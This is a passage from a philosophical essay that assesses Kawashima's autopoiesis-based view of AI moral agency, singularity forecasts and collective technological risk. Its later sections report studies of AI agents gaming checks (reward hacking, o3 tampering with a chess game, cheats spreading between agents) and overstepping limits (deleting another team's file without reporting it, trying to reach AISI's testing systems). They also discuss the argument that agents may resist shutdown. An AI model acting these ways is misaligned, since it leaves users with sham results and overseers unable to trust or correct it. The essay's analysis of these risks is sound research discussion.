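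*Levels of Abstraction and Morality* criticises Floridi and Sanders's use of all three abilities as criteria for moral agency, and their attempt to characterise systems in general as moral agents. Bacteria are a difficult case here too. A cholera bacterium reacts to its surroundings, changes without being prompted, adjusts its responses and does great harm, so it seems to qualify as a moral agent under their criteria. This is a worse problem for Floridi and Sanders than for Kawashima, because they offer their criteria as sufficient.

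In his chapter on humans and machines, Kawashima objects that Floridi describes organisms, people and computers all as information and so treats them as the same kind of thing, though he notes that Floridi denies computers can handle meaningful information. But Kawashima also lets the observer's viewpoint affect the description, so he still has to explain why the viewpoint that reveals self-production should determine who is responsible. His explanation could be that self-producing systems have something at stake.

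### Does moral status come from relationships?

Nemura rejects the search for a property that defines moral agents. In Nemura's view, the category takes shape through dealings among people, other organisms and machines, rather than being discovered first and then applied. Whether a robot is a moral agent therefore depends on how it relates to its surroundings, including human society. Nemura accepts that societies built on Enlightenment ideas of human rights currently count only certain human beings as moral agents, but thinks that robots that talk with people make it possible to use the term more widely.

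The best support for this view comes from the history of *moral patients*, beings that deserve moral consideration whether or not they can act morally themselves. In 2004 a Japanese government council decided that a human embryo was not a person but deserved special respect as the beginning of a human life. Animals and ecosystems gained moral consideration as people came to worry about cruelty and environmental damage. Nemura draws on the philosopher Kanzaki Nobutsugu, who argues that a practical problem usually comes first and philosophers then propose a criterion to help with it. Kanzaki did not think robots had reached this point, but Nemura thinks they are beginning to.

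Nemura also turns one of Nishigaki's arguments against him. Nishigaki accused Floridi of treating human beings as God's appointed managers, who decide what counts and how much. Nemura replies that anyone who uses autopoiesis to draw a firm line between organisms and machines unknowingly takes the same position. Nemura thinks such lines should be provisional, and that people should keep asking where to draw them.

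Kawashima can accept that human observers draw the line, since his tradition has always included the observer, and still maintain that cells and computers differ in the way he describes. He can also point out that most of Nemura's examples concern moral patients. Society protects embryos and forests without blaming them for anything, so recognizing more moral patients is no reason to hold more things responsible.

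Kawashima's 2016 paper suggests a further reply. He warned that people often personify things that are not alive, and feel particular affection for things modelled on living creatures. If relationships alone created moral status, a manufacturer could create it by making a robot more lovable. But he also says that if too many people become too attached to AI systems, society will have to deal with it, while remembering that the systems are still allopoietic machines and differ from both natural and juridical persons. To protect owners, for instance, a city might ban people from smashing companion robots in public. Nemura could answer that new moral patients have often gained recognition in this way, after people had already begun to care about them.

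## Does the argument answer warnings about the singularity and AI agents?

Kawashima thinks that forecasts of a "singularity", when machines would surpass human intelligence, depend on a mistaken picture of the mind. In *人間と機械との同質性と異質性のはざま*, he argues that people who look only at information see the brain and the computer as the same kind of device, except that computers keep getting faster. He concedes that, on this view, computers will eventually overtake brains. He expects similar forecasts to return for as long as people think this way, even if the present ones go out of fashion.

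This diagnosis is a fair criticism of mind uploading and of forecasts based on processor speed. It is a much weaker answer to warnings about what AI systems might do, because a system can do harm without being alive.

### Brains as slow computers

Mind uploading would move a person's mind from the body to a machine. Kawashima quotes Norbert Wiener, who thought it at least theoretically possible to send a human being and saw no absolute difference between that and sending a telegram. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that a mind in the form of a computer program could travel between planets by coded laser beam.

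Both quotations are accurate, but Wiener was closer to Kawashima than his quotation suggests. In the same chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener called people "patterns that perpetuate themselves", like whirlpools in a river. He thought it would be especially hard to keep an organism alive during such a radical reconstruction. Moravec did not share this reservation. He identified a person with the pattern and process in the head and body, and called the rest "mere jelly".

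Kawashima's theory gives a reason to doubt Moravec's idea of uploading. If meaning is value for a living thing, copying the brain's processing onto factory-made chips may leave out whatever gave that processing its meaning. A defender of uploading could propose simulating the body as well, but that would depend on whether a system can produce itself in software, which Kawashima hasn't settled. Still, Moravec has to assume that the copy would keep the meaning, and Kawashima has good grounds to reject that assumption.

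Kawashima's summary of the inventor Ray Kurzweil is less exact. According to Kawashima, Kurzweil inferred from the growth of processing speed that one computer would match a human brain by 2029, and that by 2045 about $1,000 of computing would match the brains of all humanity. But in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil expected hardware as powerful as a brain well before 2029. He gave the later date because the software would take longer to develop, partly through scanning and modelling the brain. He treated the brain as an information processor but did not think speed alone would make a machine intelligent.

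The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2014 that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a 2-gigahertz processor runs two billion cycles, ten million times as many. Kawashima presents this comparison as part of a prediction that computers will surpass the brain, but in *Superintelligence* Bostrom lists it among the advantages a machine intelligence would have if somebody built one. Bostrom defines superintelligence by how well a system performs, so his warnings do not depend on neurons and transistors being alike.

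### What an intelligence explosion needs

Kawashima also reports Bostrom's view that an AI system as intelligent as a person would improve itself and set off an "intelligence explosion". The British mathematician I. J. Good published this idea in 1965, in a passage that Hossaini quotes. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed any human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still.

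Good's argument requires that machines be better than people at designing machines, and that each improvement make the next one easy enough for the process to continue. The machines don't have to be alive or have purposes of their own.

David Chalmers divided the argument for a singularity into steps in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). The first step is that people will build human-level AI. If they build it by a method they can extend, they can then build something more intelligent. Having children is not such a method, since having more children doesn't produce more intelligent ones. The last step assumes that a more intelligent system is correspondingly better at designing intelligent systems, so the gains continue.

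Kawashima's diagnosis does apply to the first step. One of Chalmers's reasons for expecting human-level AI is that the brain is a machine and people will eventually be able to emulate it. Anyone who thinks that a living system follows rules no outsider can reconstruct will reject that. But Chalmers also argues that because evolution produced human intelligence without a designer, designers should be able to produce it too. He adds that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly intelligent or conscious. A critic of the intelligence explosion therefore does better to ask whether research keeps producing improvements, which the theory of autopoiesis doesn't help answer.

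### "The purpose put into the machine"

AI agents could be dangerous without any intelligence explosion. In the earlier example, a company asks an agent to cut its server bill. The company also wants to avoid damage but doesn't say so, so the agent deletes backups that nobody has opened for a year. Here the company has misspecified the goal. An agent could also be dangerous when the company states the goal perfectly, if it learned the wrong goal in training, such as passing whatever check the developers used.

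In both cases, a more capable agent can find more ways to reach the goal, including harmful ones. Some of these, such as getting more access or staying switched on, are useful for almost any goal. An animal avoids death because it has to keep producing itself, but an agent whose goal is to cut a bill might resist being shut down merely because it cannot cut the bill once it has stopped.

This argument requires goal-directed behaviour, meaning that the system selects actions that bring about some result, but it doesn't require self-production. It also starts from the premise that people supply the purpose, which Kawashima uses to deny that AI has biological autonomy. Wiener warned in 1960 that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

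Kawashima could object that a machine has no goals and that observers read goals into it. But one can restate the argument without mentioning goals, by saying that training has produced a system whose actions tend to pass a check and that some of those actions do harm.

Researchers have measured this behaviour, which they call *reward hacking* and which means passing a check without properly doing the job. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a reward-hacking benchmark of 20 models, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

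*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent of runs. It also describes a run much like the server example, in which the agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in tests of hacking ability, where each task limits what a model may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts any action outside those limits as cheating, whether or not the model intended to deceive. Every model AISI examined attempted to cheat at least some of the time. One task was impossible because the testers had set it up wrongly, and a model given that task ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's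 testing systems. The attempt failed but set off a security alert.

Impossible tasks can make cheating look more common than it would be in everyday use. In *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, Ward (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against a program they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game in 88 per cent of its runs and never won fairly. Gray Swan's ordinary tasks are better evidence about normal work, and the large differences between models suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. AISI likewise found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, and thinks training methods explain much of the difference.

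The tests also show that Nishigaki's statement that machines act "only as directed or programmed" is ambiguous. These agents did what their training had disposed them to do, so he could still call them heteronomous, meaning that all their purposes came from outside, even though they did not do what the people using them wanted.

### Trading programs and tenant scores

Kawashima's own account of how AI can be dangerous concerns groups of programs more than single ones. In his chapter on society and technology, he says that people make and can control each individual technology, but that connected technologies can become part of a social system that no individual controls. Human groups can also be beyond any one person's control. For example, someone who talks without pausing may seem to control a conversation, but the listener can end it by leaving.

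His best-known example is the stock-market crash of May 2010, in which trading programs set off one another's sales. According to the American regulators' joint report, published that September, a large investor had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts at a rate of 9 per cent of recent trading volume, regardless of price. As high-speed traders passed the contracts back and forth, the volume rose, and the program sold faster. These details matter for his argument because they show that a badly specified goal helped to cause the collective failure.

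Kawashima also says the Dow fell by more than 9 per cent within minutes, but according to the report, that was roughly the fall for the whole day up to its lowest point. The sudden part was 5 or 6 per cent. He is right that people could not react in time, but an automatic five-second pause in futures trading, which people had built into the market beforehand, helped to stop the fall.

Recent experiments with AI agents support his emphasis on groups. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked on shared problems and could see their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told them that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before there were any submissions to see. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per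 cent cheated.

Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". When agents that had seen an accepted cheat were given a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen nothing. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. A company that tested its agents only one at a time would miss most of these effects.

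These results are awkward for Kawashima's argument. He attributes the autonomy in the crash to a social system, which consists of communications, and he holds that a message has only latent meaning until a person interprets it. But agents can copy cheats from a shared record without a human reading it. He would have to say either that such a group is not a social system, although it behaves much like the trading programs, or that communication can take place without people. He also seems too confident that people can control each individual technology, since single models went beyond their limits in AISI's tests.

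He also warns that when AI comes between people in a social system, the system can develop a distorted autonomy that excludes some of them. Computers also increasingly observe people by analysing their movements, searches, purchases and posts. Suppose a screening program gives a tenant a low score because they once paid the rent late. Other landlords buy the same score, so the tenant ends up with a worse address and a shorter rental history, which lower the score further. The tenant could become homeless even though each program does what its owner wants and no landlord chose that outcome.

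The risk argument for agents may not cover this kind of harm, because it can occur without any agent pursuing a mistaken goal. The tenant might receive compensation afterwards under Kawashima's collective responsibility, but someone would first have to notice the pattern across many separate refusals.

### Machines that feed themselves

Hossaini accepts nearly the same contrast between organisms and machines, but draws a warning from it. He considers Good's intelligence explosion logically possible but biologically implausible, because intelligence alone doesn't motivate anything. Organisms act independently because they must take in energy to maintain themselves. A bacterium does this, whereas a virus outside a cell is inert. He sees a greater danger in the "biodigital agents" described earlier, which would act independently for the same reason and could spread like an invasive species.

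Kawashima treats the line between organisms and machines mainly as a reason not to mistake machines for persons, while Hossaini argues that engineers should keep machines from crossing it. He proposes standards that would bar machines from drawing energy directly from their environment, and energy audits of computer networks to detect any that had begun to act like organisms.

These measures would help against the machines he has in mind, but they would not have caught the agent that deleted another team's file. It ran on electricity somebody else supplied, and its energy use might not have looked unusual. Hossaini is right that intelligence alone supplies no motive, but a task from a user is enough to make an agent act. The distinction between organisms and machines matters more when people try to stop a system. They can cut the power to an agent that depends on their servers, but a machine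 that found its own energy and replaced itself would be much harder to stop.

### Does AI that does AI research produce itself?

AI systems now do some of the work of building better ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how far coding agents speed up the company's own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

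The research organisation METR spent 11 weeks studying the same question at Anthropic. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

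These findings bear on Good's argument. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, also considers the process dangerous but points to limits on its speed. Progress depends on chips and data as well as research, and AI directly speeds up only the research. Researchers also find the easiest ideas first, and all their experiments share limited computing power.

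By Kawashima's criterion, AI research by AI is still some way from self-production. Unlike a cell, which makes its own enzymes, a model does not make the chips it runs on. A model that helps to train its successor also stays unchanged itself, so it resembles a parent more than a cell that renews its own parts.

One could instead look at the whole company, including its staff, models and data centres. Kawashima already counts a company as autopoietic. But if agents took over its communications and no person read them, then by his rule about meaning the company would become less autopoietic, even as it relied less on people to build the next model. The research would move at the same speed whichever description he chose.

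Automated research may do more to weaken Kawashima's premise that people set AI's purposes. Kurihara Satoshi, a professor at Keio University, expects people to give autonomous AI an abstract goal, such as keeping a house clean, and let it choose the sub-goals. He warns that people could lose control completely if AI rewrote its own purposes, though he thinks the first human design would still influence what came later. An agent that chose the training rewards for its successor would be a step toward AI rewriting its own purposes. People would still have set the original purpose, but they might not have checked what the successor learned to pursue. AISI considers cheating especially dangerous in work where success is hard to verify, such as AI safety research.
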